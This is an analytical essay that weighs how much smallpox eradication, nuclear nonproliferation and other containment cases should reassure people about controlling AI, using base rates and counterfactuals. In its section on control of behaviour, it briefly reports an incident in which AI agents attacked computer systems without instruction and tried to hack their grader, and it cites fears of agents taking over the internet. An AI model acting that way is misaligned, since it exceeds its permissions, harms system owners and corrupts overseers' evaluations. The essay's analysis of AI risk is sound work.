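# How much a few rare containment successes should reassure us about controlling AI

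## The argument from past successes and what it claims

Containment is the effort to stop a hazard, such as a disease or a weapon, from spreading or coming into use. People who debate the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite a few cases in which containment seems to have worked. A vaccination campaign eradicated smallpox. Nine states have nuclear weapons, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy warned of in 1963. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and no visible disaster followed. Some people infer from cases like these that the risks of AI can be controlled too.

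A containment success is a case in which people deliberately stopped a real hazard from spreading or coming into use for a stated period. An attempt is any serious effort at containment, whether it succeeded, failed or is still under way. People who argue from past successes usually don't say how many attempts were made.

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) give a very short version of the argument in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. They write that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Their "must" states a duty, but a duty to govern AI makes sense only if governing it is feasible, and they use the past cases to make that believable.

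In full, the argument needs four premises:

1. People have contained serious hazards before.
2. Their efforts produced those results, and luck did not.
3. The cases people cite fairly represent what happens when people try.
4. Advanced AI resembles the earlier hazards in the respects that made containment work.

The argument's conclusion is that people can control the risks of advanced AI. Short versions give only the opening premise and the conclusion, leaving readers to supply the premises in between. Each of those missing premises could be false even if the others are true. For instance, a weapon can go unused through luck, and a real victory over a virus may hold no lesson for software.

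### Two readings of the nuclear record

Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons and existential risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, made a more careful case in a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk. He argues against the belief that powerful technologies inevitably spread. Jet engines, microwave ovens and computers date from the same decade as the atomic bomb and are now everywhere, but the bomb remains rare, although knowledge of how to build one soon spread and even states of modest means could do it. His main explanation is that most governments weighed the benefits against the drawbacks and decided not to build one.

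Robichaud offers a counterexample to fatalism rather than a forecast. He draws the limited lesson that "the possible is not inevitable," and he warns that analogies between nuclear technology and AI can break down quickly. He only asks whether norms of caution might form around the most powerful AI systems.

Mustafa Suleyman draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same history. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind, now runs Microsoft AI, and wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman 2024) describes a "seemingly immutable law" by which every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads widely. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 of them fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after inventing his automobile, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion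 internal combustion engines.

People did try to resist some of these waves. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a wiki page that paraphrases the book, lists efforts against the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a weaving device), along with general resistance to foreign technology in Tokugawa Japan and in China under the Qianlong emperor. None of them worked in the long run. Suleyman calls nuclear weapons "at best a very partial and uneasy exception" to his law, pointing to the thousands of warheads still deployed, the pressure from new states that want the bomb, and a long series of accidents and close calls.

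Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, responds to the popular argument that we have contained technologies before, such as cars, planes and medicines. He says regulation is essential but not enough, because regulators prepare for what they can anticipate, rules do not stop accidents or determined wrongdoers, and governments that want to restrain a technology also want to lead in it. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him more bluntly calling "We've done it before" "the classic pessimism-averse answer". Pessimism aversion is his term for the habit of looking away from conclusions one dislikes. He thinks AI is an especially hard case, and a review from NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, lists his four reasons: the new technologies have very general uses, evolve extremely fast,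 let small actors do outsized damage, and increasingly act on their own.

In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs use chapter titles to trace how Suleyman's book moves from "Containment Is Not Possible" to "Containment Must Be Possible" and then to ten steps toward it. They count three-fourths of the book as support for "not possible", and they wonder whether Suleyman falls into the pessimism aversion he warns against. Their worry seems fair, because people's urgent need for containment is a good reason to work on it but no evidence that the work will succeed.

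Robichaud and Suleyman agree on most of the facts about nuclear weapons, and much of their disagreement is about what counts as containment. Robichaud counts the states that have the bomb, and nine out of nearly two hundred looks like a success. Suleyman (2025), in the book excerpt *FROM THE PAGE*, defines containment as the overarching ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment. Nuclear weapons don't meet that definition, because nobody is in a position to close the arsenals down. Anyone who cites a containment success therefore has to say which hazard people stopped, to what degree and for how long.

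### Possible, likely, in time

The sentence "AI can be controlled" can carry any of three conclusions, and they differ a good deal in strength:

- **Control is possible.** Some course of action open to people would keep the hazard within bounds.
- **Control is likely.** People will more probably than not find such a course and follow it.
- **Control will come in time.** People will follow it before the hazard does the damage they fear.

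One genuine success is enough to refute the claim that containment never works, even if a hundred other attempts failed. Robichaud's counterexample therefore refutes Suleyman's law about "every foundational technology". Suleyman partly concedes this when he speaks of an exception. With that exception, the law describes a strong tendency.

Even so, the nuclear case removes only one reason for despair about AI, the belief that containment of this kind has never worked. It does not contradict someone who argues that AI has some feature earlier hazards lacked, which makes it impossible to contain.

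We also can't infer a success rate from a single success. One success disproves the claim that containment never works, whether it came from two attempts or two hundred, but the success rate is 50 percent in the first case and half a percent in the second. To conclude that controlling AI is likely to work, and not just possible, we need to know how many attempts there were in total and have some reason to think that AI is comparable to them.

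In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and that the right choices can make it very small. He bases this on what careful training, testing and oversight can do, not on the history of smallpox or nuclear weapons. But his claim is only about what would follow from the right choices. A record of past attempts could help show how often people facing a serious hazard have made them.

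The argument also depends on having enough time. Robichaud notes that it took three decades, and shocks such as India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of a secret Iraqi weapons programme in 1991, to build a stronger and more universal system of nuclear controls. He means this as encouragement, since weak early rules can improve if there is enough warning. For AI the same history could just as well be discouraging, because controls that take thirty years to mature would be of little use if the hazard arrived in two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that AI's growing role in building its own successors could, if left unchecked, outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet, and he argued that even an extra year or two, spent well,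 could greatly reduce the danger. He may be wrong about the dates.

The chance that control comes in time equals the chance that it ever comes, multiplied by the chance that, if it comes, it comes before the harm. If those chances were 80 percent and 50 percent, control would probably come eventually, but the chance of it coming in time would be 40 percent.

### Control of spread and control of behaviour

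"Control" can also mean either limiting who can build, hold or use a technology (control of spread) or ensuring that an AI system acts within the limits its operators set (control of behaviour).

Nearly all the usual examples involve controlling the spread of something rather than its behaviour. Nonproliferation limits who has nuclear weapons. A warhead has no aims of its own, so the uncertainty is about what its owners will do. The smallpox campaign stopped a virus from passing between people, which differs from limiting who holds a technology but is still much closer to controlling spread than to controlling behaviour. The staged release of GPT-2 controlled who got access to which version of the model, and when.

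Many fears about advanced AI concern its behaviour. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Limits on who may own such agents would not have helped much, because the agents' own operators had lost control of them. Robichaud also recognises this difficulty, writing that nuclear inspectors try to separate peaceful from military uses, whereas AI safety experts worry just as much about civilian systems that are powerful and misaligned, or pursuing aims their makers did not intend.

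Suleyman's own emphasis has moved in this direction. His 2024 essay is mostly about proliferation. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asks how anyone will contain, let alone align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. By "contain" he means securing and controlling the system, and by "align" he means making it care enough about humans not to harm them, so both belong to control of behaviour. He adds that people would have to do this constantly and forever, and that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer as to how. In January 2026 he wanted developers to put containment ahead of full alignment, according to LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Warns Industry Against Rushing AI Development*. By 1 December he had told the news site Axios that developers should not build a system they cannot align, according to The News International's *Microsoft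 executives draw a red line* (2026).

That last position connects control of a system's behavior with control of its spread. If nobody can make a system behave, the remaining option is for nobody to build it, which is control of spread with no permitted owners. The nuclear record is relevant to that option because many governments that could have built a weapon chose not to, but it is no evidence about whether engineers can keep an AI system within limits once they have built it.

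The same division appears in a strategy that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have drawn from the history of national security. According to a summary by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, two of its three parts are nonproliferation and deterrence. Deterrence here means threatening to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance in AI. Both parts are aimed at states and other actors. The summary describes the control of increasingly autonomous systems as a separate challenge.

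### Four concepts for weighing the cases

A **base rate** is the share of attempts in a defined group that succeeded. If a driving school sent 200 learners to the test and 120 passed, the base rate is 60 percent. Seeing a photograph of one learner holding a licence would not help anyone estimate that rate.

A **reference class** is the group of past cases to which someone compares a new case. A couple planning a new kitchen will get a longer time estimate from renovations in century-old houses with bad wiring than from all kitchen renovations in the country. Both estimates rest on real data, and the couple has to decide which group their house belongs to. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), raises this problem for AI in its subtitle, which asks whether the nuclear case offers "transferable lessons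 or false equivalence". It mentions, among other differences, that much of AI will be fairly easy to replicate once someone has paid for the first version.

A **selection effect** is a distortion caused by some cases being more likely than others to be recorded or remembered. Someone who asks around a gym in March whether New Year's resolutions last will hear mostly yes, because the people who gave up are no longer there. The same effect can mislead optimists about containment when they cite only famous successes, but it can also mislead pessimists. A reviewer in Raspberry Pi Official Magazine complained that Suleyman supports his view with "a handful of cherry-picked examples". Printing presses and car engines are easy to think of because they spread, while a technology that people stopped early may have left little trace.

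A **likelihood ratio** is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose a colleague walks into a windowless office with a wet umbrella. If the chance of that is 60 percent when it is raining and 2 percent when it is dry, the ratio is 30, so seeing the umbrella multiplies the odds of rain by 30. Seeing that the colleague is wearing shoes would barely change the odds, because people wear shoes in any weather and the ratio is therefore about 1.

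The fact that containment has succeeded at least once can be weak evidence that it works often. In fifty independent attempts, at least one success is practically certain if containment works half the time, and still about 92 percent likely (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) if it works one time in twenty. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.08, so learning that there was a success barely favours the higher rate. The number of successes would distinguish the two rates easily, because we would expect about 25 at the higher rate and two or three at the lower.

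Testing the argument therefore starts with counting attempts at control, first the campaigns to eradicate diseases, then the effort to limit nuclear weapons, then treaties and weapons bans more widely. The count has to include the cases that people forget, and successes due to control have to be separated from those due to luck. The next questions are what so few cases can show statistically, how closely they resemble AI, and what AI's own record adds. We can judge how much reassurance is left only after these steps.

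## Counting the attempts to eradicate diseases

Diseases are a good place to start counting because the campaigns against them had public targets and outcomes that anyone can check. Eradicating a disease means permanently ending new infections worldwide through deliberate effort, so that people can stop taking measures against it. Eliminating a disease means ending new infections in one country or region, where people still have to vaccinate or watch for new cases because the disease could return from outside.

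Eradication is a stricter standard than most kinds of containment. A campaign that cuts a disease by 95 percent and then stalls has failed to eradicate it, even if it spared millions of people.

### Eight campaigns, two successes

Donald Henderson, who ran the World Health Organization's (WHO) smallpox programme, counted seven global campaigns to eradicate a disease, of which only the one against smallpox had succeeded. In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, Henderson and Klepac (2013) name four that failed: hookworm (an intestinal parasite), yellow fever, yaws (a disfiguring bacterial infection) and malaria. The other two, against polio and Guinea worm, were still running in 2013 and continue today.

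Henderson's count covers only human diseases, so it omits the successful eradication of rinderpest, a cattle disease. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization announced that eradication on 28 June 2011, ten years after the last recorded case, according to *The niche reduction approach*.

| Disease | Global campaign | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hookworm | 1910s and 1920s | Failed |
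| Yellow fever | From 1915 | Failed |
| Yaws | 1952 to 1964, and again from 2012 | Failed; the new campaign missed its 2020 target |
| Malaria | 1955 to 1969 | Failed, though WHO kept the goal |
| Smallpox | 1959 to 1980 | Success; last natural case in 1977 |
| Rinderpest | 1994 to 2011 | Success; last case in 2001 |
| Guinea worm | From 1980 | Unfinished |
| Polio | From 1988 | Unfinished |

Several of these entries are disputable. *Yaws* treats the programme of 1952 to 1964 as an eradication campaign, and reports that it reached 300 million people in 46 countries and cut the disease by 95 percent. But *Eradication of Yaws* reports that the World Health Assembly's 1949 resolution referred to controlling yaws and related infections. If the aim was control, the programme did rather well. Yaws can therefore enter the list once, twice or not at all. Hookworm is also doubtful, since *Yaws* names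 yellow fever as the first disease targeted for worldwide eradication.

The attempt to eradicate malaria seems better classed as failed than as unfinished. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* dates the end of the campaign to 1969. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* points out that WHO "re-examined" the goal that year but never officially dropped it. However, if a goal on paper were enough for an attempt to count as unfinished, hardly any attempt would ever count as failed.

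These choices change the success rate a good deal:

| Way of counting | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human diseases only, as Henderson counted | 1 | 7 | 14% |
| All eight diseases | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| All eight, with yaws entered twice | 2 | 9 | 22% |
| All eight, without hookworm | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Finished campaigns only | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| Finished campaigns only, with the old yaws programme left out and malaria called unfinished | 2 | 4 | 50% |
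| All eight, if polio and Guinea worm both succeed in the end | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Two in eight is the most straightforward figure. The counts that reach 50 percent need either generous labels or victories that haven't happened yet.

Counting regional campaigns would raise the success rate. In 1985 the countries of the Americas set out to eliminate polio by 1990, and they missed that date by about eight months. They have also stopped measles and rubella. But nobody has an equally good list of regional campaigns that failed, so we can't calculate their success rate. Regional successes also need constant upkeep. Wild polio (the natural virus, not a strain descended from the vaccine) paralysed a child in Malawi in 2021 and eight people in Mozambique in 2022, years after both countries had eliminated it.

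Even the global rates come from a favourable sample, because planners choose diseases they think they can eradicate. In 1993 an international task force reviewed more than 80 infectious diseases and judged only six eradicable.

### Why the smallpox campaign worked

Smallpox survived only by passing from person to person. No animal carried it, and patients died or recovered within weeks, and survivors were then immune. Suppose each patient would infect five others in a town where nobody is immune. If vaccination protects four people in five, each patient infects only one other on average, and the outbreak stays level. If it protects more than that, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and the chain eventually ends. Once people stopped passing smallpox on, it had no natural way to return.

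Health workers could also see where the virus was, because nearly everyone who could pass it on had an unmistakable rash. Nobody needed a laboratory to confirm a case. In Indonesia a single worker could map outbreaks over a wide area by visiting schools and showing pupils a picture of a child with smallpox. Children between 8 and 12 knew which villages and even which houses had it.

The vaccine suited poor, hot countries. One dose gave long-lasting protection, and the freeze-dried form survived more than a month at 37°C, so teams could travel without refrigerators. A blister at the site showed that the vaccination had worked. A new forked needle used a quarter of the normal dose, and a person with fifteen minutes of training could vaccinate 500 people a day. But in 1967 perhaps 80 percent or more of the vaccine intended for the programme was seriously substandard, and not all of it met the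 requirements until 1973.

With these advantages, the campaign did not have to vaccinate everyone. Health centres reported cases each week, and a small team then went to each outbreak, vaccinated the people around the patient and looked for more cases. This method, called ring vaccination, worked because people usually became infectious only once they fell ill, about two weeks after catching the virus, and a vaccination within a few days of exposure could still protect them.

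In India, reports of cases arrived too late, so 130,000 health workers searched village to village and eventually house to house. In their early searches, they found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. They found the country's last case a little over 18 months after the first search.

Popular accounts often give ring vaccination most of the credit, but Henderson thought the reliable vaccine mattered even more. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi got rid of smallpox before they had any system of surveillance and containment.

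### What the failed campaigns lacked

The campaign against yellow fever attacked the mosquitoes that carried the virus between people in towns. In the 1930s, researchers found that the virus also circulated among monkeys in tropical forests, so even clearing it from every town would not have eradicated it. An effective vaccine has existed since the late 1930s, but the disease is still endemic in many countries.

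Doctors had no vaccine against hookworm, and infection did not give people lasting immunity. Drugs could clear the worms, but people who went back to walking barefoot on contaminated soil picked up new ones. Keeping people free of worms required latrines in millions of homes.

One injection of penicillin cures yaws, which made it look easier to eradicate, but many infected people have no visible sores. The teams soon found that treating only the obvious cases reduced the disease only briefly, so they began treating household contacts as well, and whole populations where more than 10 percent had it. Cured patients could also catch yaws again, and the last 5 percent of cases were enough for it to come back.

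The malaria campaign sprayed insecticide inside houses to stop mosquitoes from carrying the parasite between people. No malaria vaccine existed, many infected people had no symptoms, and both mosquitoes and parasites evolved resistance to the chemicals used against them. Lack of money was not the main problem, since the campaign spent more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, whereas WHO's smallpox budget was $2.4 million a year plus voluntary contributions.

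Rinderpest supports the same explanation with one correction. Its vaccine was also heat-stable, and independent centres checked the quality, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond*. Rinderpest infected wild animals such as buffalo, but it still died out because it could not persist for long in wild herds once cattle were immune. The explanation should therefore depend on whether a disease can survive outside the population that people can protect.

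Anyone can find a missing condition after a campaign has failed, and with so few campaigns, almost any list of conditions can fit the results. A forecast is better evidence. In August 1980, three months after WHO declared smallpox eradicated, Henderson and the virologist Frank Fenner gave the keynote speeches at a meeting called to choose the next target. Both said that no suitable disease existed. The audience did not welcome this, and Henderson recalled that nobody invited them to the many meetings that followed. Forty-six years later, smallpox is still the only human disease that has been eradicated.

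A more hopeful argument is that people learn from one campaign to the next, but this learning has evidently not made up for other diseases being harder to eradicate. Henderson, in *Eradication*, credits part of the smallpox success to lessons from the malaria failure, and he thought the polio and Guinea worm programmes had in turn applied the lessons of smallpox. Both programmes are now decades late.

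### How long the last stretch takes

Guinea worm is a parasite that people swallow in pond water, inside tiny water fleas. About a year later, a worm up to three feet long comes out through the skin. Sufferers often put the burning wound in water, where the worm releases thousands of larvae, restarting the cycle. No vaccine or medicine exists. The eradication campaign relies on cloth filters, clean wells, a chemical that kills water fleas, and persuading people with emerging worms to stay out of the water.

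The effort to eradicate Guinea worm disease has worked remarkably well. An estimated 3.5 million people had the disease in 1986, and 1,060 had it in 2011. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports 10 human cases in 2025. Four were in Chad, four in Ethiopia and two in South Sudan, according to CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate*.

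The campaign has nevertheless missed its target dates repeatedly. By 2013 it was 13 years past the target Henderson cited. *Yaws Eradication* noted that cases had fallen by 41 percent in 2011 and estimated that the disease could be gone by 2015 at this pace. But a fall of 41 percent a year would still have left about 128 cases in 2015, and would have taken 14 years to bring the number below one. A constant percentage decline removes fewer cases each year, so eliminating the last ones takes a long time even when nothing goes wrong.

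The campaign to eradicate Guinea worm suffered a setback in 2012, when health workers found infected dogs in Chad. Infected cats and baboons followed. WHO's *Summary of the Fortieth Meeting of the International Task Force* (2026) reports 683 animal infections in 2025, or 68 for every human case. Cameroon had been certified free of the worm since 2007, but WHO is reclassifying it as endemic after years of infected dogs and a few human cases near the Chadian border.

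Cases fell by 99.9 percent between 1986 and 2010, which hid the problem. The decline seemed to confirm that people understood the parasite, so the programme saw little need for rigorous research into its biology. The programme still has no molecular test that can detect the worm before it emerges. In 2025, researchers tested the blood of 800 dogs in Chad and found signs of exposure even among animals they had presumed uninfected, including puppies, although related parasites may explain some of these results.

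WHO's target for eradication is 2030. But a country needs three full years without a case before it can be certified, and WHO then requires three more years of global surveillance. Even if the last infection had come in December 2025, WHO could not declare eradication before the end of 2031.

Progress against polio has been less steady. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists 176 wild cases in 2019 and 6 in 2021, when the campaign would have seemed nearly finished, but 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025.

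The early count for 2026 was just as misleading. *Polio News* (2026), published by GPEI, the partnership that runs the campaign, reported 18 wild cases by late July, compared with 19 at the same point in 2025. Afghanistan had 42 by 23 October, twice its total for all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Herriman's *Polio* (2026) put the Afghan figure at 50 two weeks later. Pakistan had 11 by the start of December, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026). This makes at least 61 wild cases worldwide in 2026, more than in 2025.

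Afghan officials attribute the rise to refugees returning from Pakistan, while virus samples from Pakistan's Khyber district are genetically linked to Afghanistan. Both accounts may be right, since people carry the virus across the border in both directions.

The campaign to eradicate polio was meant to take 12 years and finish by 2000, but it is now in its 39th year. It extended its deadline four times between 2000 and 2010, then began another push in 2013 that it hoped would stop wild polio by the end of 2015. In July 2024, WHO's *Statement of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024) gave 2026 as the target for certifying eradication. Four months later, WHO's *Statement of the fortieth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024) gave 2027. By November 2025, the commission that would certify eradication thought it "highly unlikely" that transmission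 would stop by the end of 2026 and saw no chance of certification before 2029, according to GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification*.

Polio lacks two features that made smallpox easier to eradicate. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread undetected, as it once did in Sudan for up to five years. The oral vaccine also needs refrigeration and several doses. The remaining virus is concentrated where vaccinators have the most trouble reaching children. Afghanistan has allowed no house-to-house vaccination since October 2024, and fighting limits access to parts of north-western Pakistan.

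The oral polio vaccine has itself caused outbreaks. It contains a live, weakened virus, which can pass between poorly vaccinated children and mutate until it paralyses people again. In 2025 such strains caused 246 cases, almost five times as many as wild polio.

### What happened to smallpox afterwards

Laboratories still kept smallpox in freezers after it had disappeared from the wild. In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, a medical photographer named Janet Parker fell ill in Birmingham, England. She worked one floor above a university laboratory that studied the virus. She died on 11 September, and her mother caught a mild case and survived. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory and suspected that it had spread through a ventilation duct, but a court acquitted the university, and the route is still in dispute. In 1966, another photographer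 in the same medical school building had caught a mild form of smallpox, and around 70 people became infected.

After Parker's death, governments agreed to destroy their smallpox stocks or hand them over, and since the 1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have had permission to keep the virus. But in July 2014 a government scientist clearing out a cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and tests showed that two of them still held live virus. Vials labelled "smallpox" also turned up in a freezer in Pennsylvania in 2021, but they contained only the harmless related virus used in the vaccine.

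The best recent count of laboratory accidents covers all pathogens. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2024), Stuart Blacksell and colleagues searched journals and news reports and found 16 escapes and 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died. In three of the escapes, the SARS virus got out of laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing within a year of health authorities stopping its spread in 2003.

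These numbers are minimums, because many accidents never appear in a journal or newspaper. They also can't give a rate of escape, because nobody knows how many laboratories handled the pathogens or for how long. A count of escapes is also a poor measure of harm. A single leak from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019 exposed people to brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock, and more than 10,000 of them later tested positive.

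No escape has brought smallpox back. In 1978 health workers quickly traced and vaccinated Parker's contacts, in a country where many adults already had some immunity. Routine vaccination ended around 1980, so most people alive today have no immunity, and a similar accident would now be harder to stop.

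## Judging how far the spread of nuclear weapons was contained

The campaigns against diseases all aimed at zero cases, but nuclear nonproliferation has no such target. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. That is a good result if 25 states would otherwise have them, but nonproliferation efforts didn't reduce the number if it would have been nine anyway.

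A **counterfactual** is what would have happened without an intervention. The intervention's effect is the difference between that and what did happen. Suppose a school hires a crossing guard and no car hits a child that year. The guard has probably done some good if cars used to hit two children a year, but has probably made little difference if the street had no accidents in the previous 20 years. Anyone who credits nonproliferation with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states at nine has to say how many there would be without it.

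### Three forecasts from 1963

Most people use Kennedy's figures for how far nuclear weapons might have spread. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban treaty. He replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He then described a possible 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had the weapons.

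People who repeat Kennedy's warning of 15 to 25 nuclear powers tend to omit two details. His total included the four existing powers, whereas *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a review of six decades of nuclear forecasts, describes 15 to 25 new ones. He also made the forecast conditional on the test-ban talks failing. They partly succeeded in August 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. His forecast is therefore a counterfactual, but he made it while arguing for the treaty, which gave him a reason to make the alternative sound bad.

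His warning drew on a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, had sent him a month earlier. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that McNamara thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought more could follow as the cost fell. China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India tested a device a year later, and South Africa built weapons after that. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

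McNamara's memorandum also had a table of 19 countries, with a column for how much each one wanted nuclear weapons. Kennedy did not mention these assessments in public. McNamara rated only France and China "high". Israel and Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) were "moderate to high", and West Germany was "moderate". Ten were "low" or "very low", although he thought India and Japan might change their minds if China got the bomb.

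In June 1963 the American intelligence agencies' forecast was much calmer. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* listed eight countries that could build nuclear weapons within ten years, but concluded that only China had started and that Israel would probably try. It forecast no "widespread proliferation" in that decade. According to the report, only time and "self-imposed restraints" kept the other six from building them. Cost was not much of an obstacle, since a minimal programme would need $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion.

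Depending on which forecast we use, nonproliferation had a large effect or none:

| Forecast from 1963 | Nuclear states expected | Actual number at that date | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 15 or 20 by 1975 | 7, counting India | 8 to 13 fewer |
| McNamara | Up to 12 by 1973 | 6 | Up to 6 fewer |
| CIA | 5 or 6 by 1973 | 6 | None |

The "none" in the last row needs some care because the CIA was predicting what would happen under the policies of the time, and some of those policies were already holding states back. It thought West German interest in a national bomb would rise if Germans came to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. So the restraint it called self-imposed depended partly on an American promise. Without such promises, there might well have been more than six nuclear states. But Kennedy's number still isn't the obvious baseline,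 because well-informed people in his own government expected something close to what happened.

### Why so many forecasts were too high

Kennedy's pessimism was normal for the time. Yusuf found that most forecasts of how far the bomb would spread were far too pessimistic, and that independent experts erred more than intelligence agencies. One reason was that forecasters looked at which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of industrial and technical strength to conclude that 12 more countries could produce plutonium weapons within five years. That year Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that every country able to make atomic weapons had so far done so. But Canada had probably been able to make them since 1957, and the CIA noted that it had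 chosen not to.

Forecasts also shifted after new nuclear tests. In 1962 the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox argued that India, Sweden, Israel and Canada could all build the bomb but would probably keep declining to. They were right about two of the four. After China's test in 1964, Beaton forecast 32 potential nuclear states by 1995, one of the gloomiest forecasts of the Cold War. In 1966 the CIA named India as the only country likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years, but a year after India's 1974 test it listed ten others with both the potential and the incentive. Of those ten, only Pakistan and South Africa went on to build weapons, and the list did not include North Korea, which also built them.

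Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts and policymakers have long shared a "proliferation paradigm", which treats the spread of nuclear weapons as the normal course of history. People who hold this view will look for a reason why each state without a bomb doesn't have one, and will be quick to credit a policy.

A good reply to all this is that a forecast can fail because people acted on it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that the fear that civilian reactors would lead to bombs was partly a "self-defeating prophecy". Governments acted on that fear by closely watching countries with reactors and making them dependent on foreign suppliers. A country with a nuclear energy programme therefore became more likely to get caught if it also worked on weapons, and had more to lose from sanctions.

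We would see the same nine nuclear-armed states whether the alarm about proliferation was mistaken or prompted efforts that worked, so the failed forecast doesn't show which happened. To find out, we need to look at whether individual countries had started towards a bomb and, if so, what made them stop.

### How many states tried

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, reviewed the history country by country and found that 31 states had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s, 17 had launched one and 10 had acquired deliverable weapons. The 10 include South Africa, which later gave up its weapons. These counts are slightly uncertain, because another published summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17.

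Other researchers have counted the states that could have made fuel for a bomb, whether or not they wanted one. This capacity, called nuclear latency, is the ability to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) reports 31 such states between 1939 and 2012, and *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) reports 32. Bleek's count is also 31, but it is a count of states that explored weapons, not of states that could make the fuel.

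Here is the share of states that did not acquire nuclear weapons, for each possible denominator:

| Group | States | Acquired weapons | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries today | 195 | 10 | 95% |
| Could make bomb fuel at some point | 32 | 10 | 69% |
| At least explored a weapons programme | 31 | 10 | 68% |
| Launched a programme | 17 | 10 | 41% |
| Launched a programme, without the six states armed before 1970 | 11 | 4 | 64% |

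The 95 percent figure is nearly useless as a measure of containment because it counts as a success every small country that never had a reactor or an enemy worth deterring. Most of those countries posed no hazard to contain, so the states that tried to build nuclear weapons are a better group to look at.

But 41 percent seems too low, because it counts the American bomb as a failure of containment when nobody was in a position to contain it. The last row leaves out the six states that had the bomb before the main treaty against its spread came into force in 1970. Of the remaining eleven that launched programmes, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded and seven did not. I prefer this row for comparing nuclear weapons with other hazards, though Bleek's count starts in the 1930s, so some of the seven may have stopped before the treaty existed.

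The numerator also depends on which states are counted. *Atomic Ambiguity* counts 13 states that have ever had nuclear weapons, presumably because it includes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up.

These rates can't include states that would have launched a programme but were deterred. Fourteen states explored the idea of nuclear weapons and went no further, and seven more launched a programme and then stopped. If nonproliferation policy made a difference, those 21 states are the best places to look for its effect.

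### What held the others back

People have proposed at least six explanations for why nuclear weapons didn't spread further: the treaty and its inspections, allies' promises of protection, export controls, sanctions and military force, a norm against having the bomb, and lack of interest. They can all be partly true, but a few cases help to separate them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gets the most credit for containment. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, five recognised nuclear states promise to pursue disarmament, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026), an article from a nuclear security nonprofit, credits the treaty and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear states.

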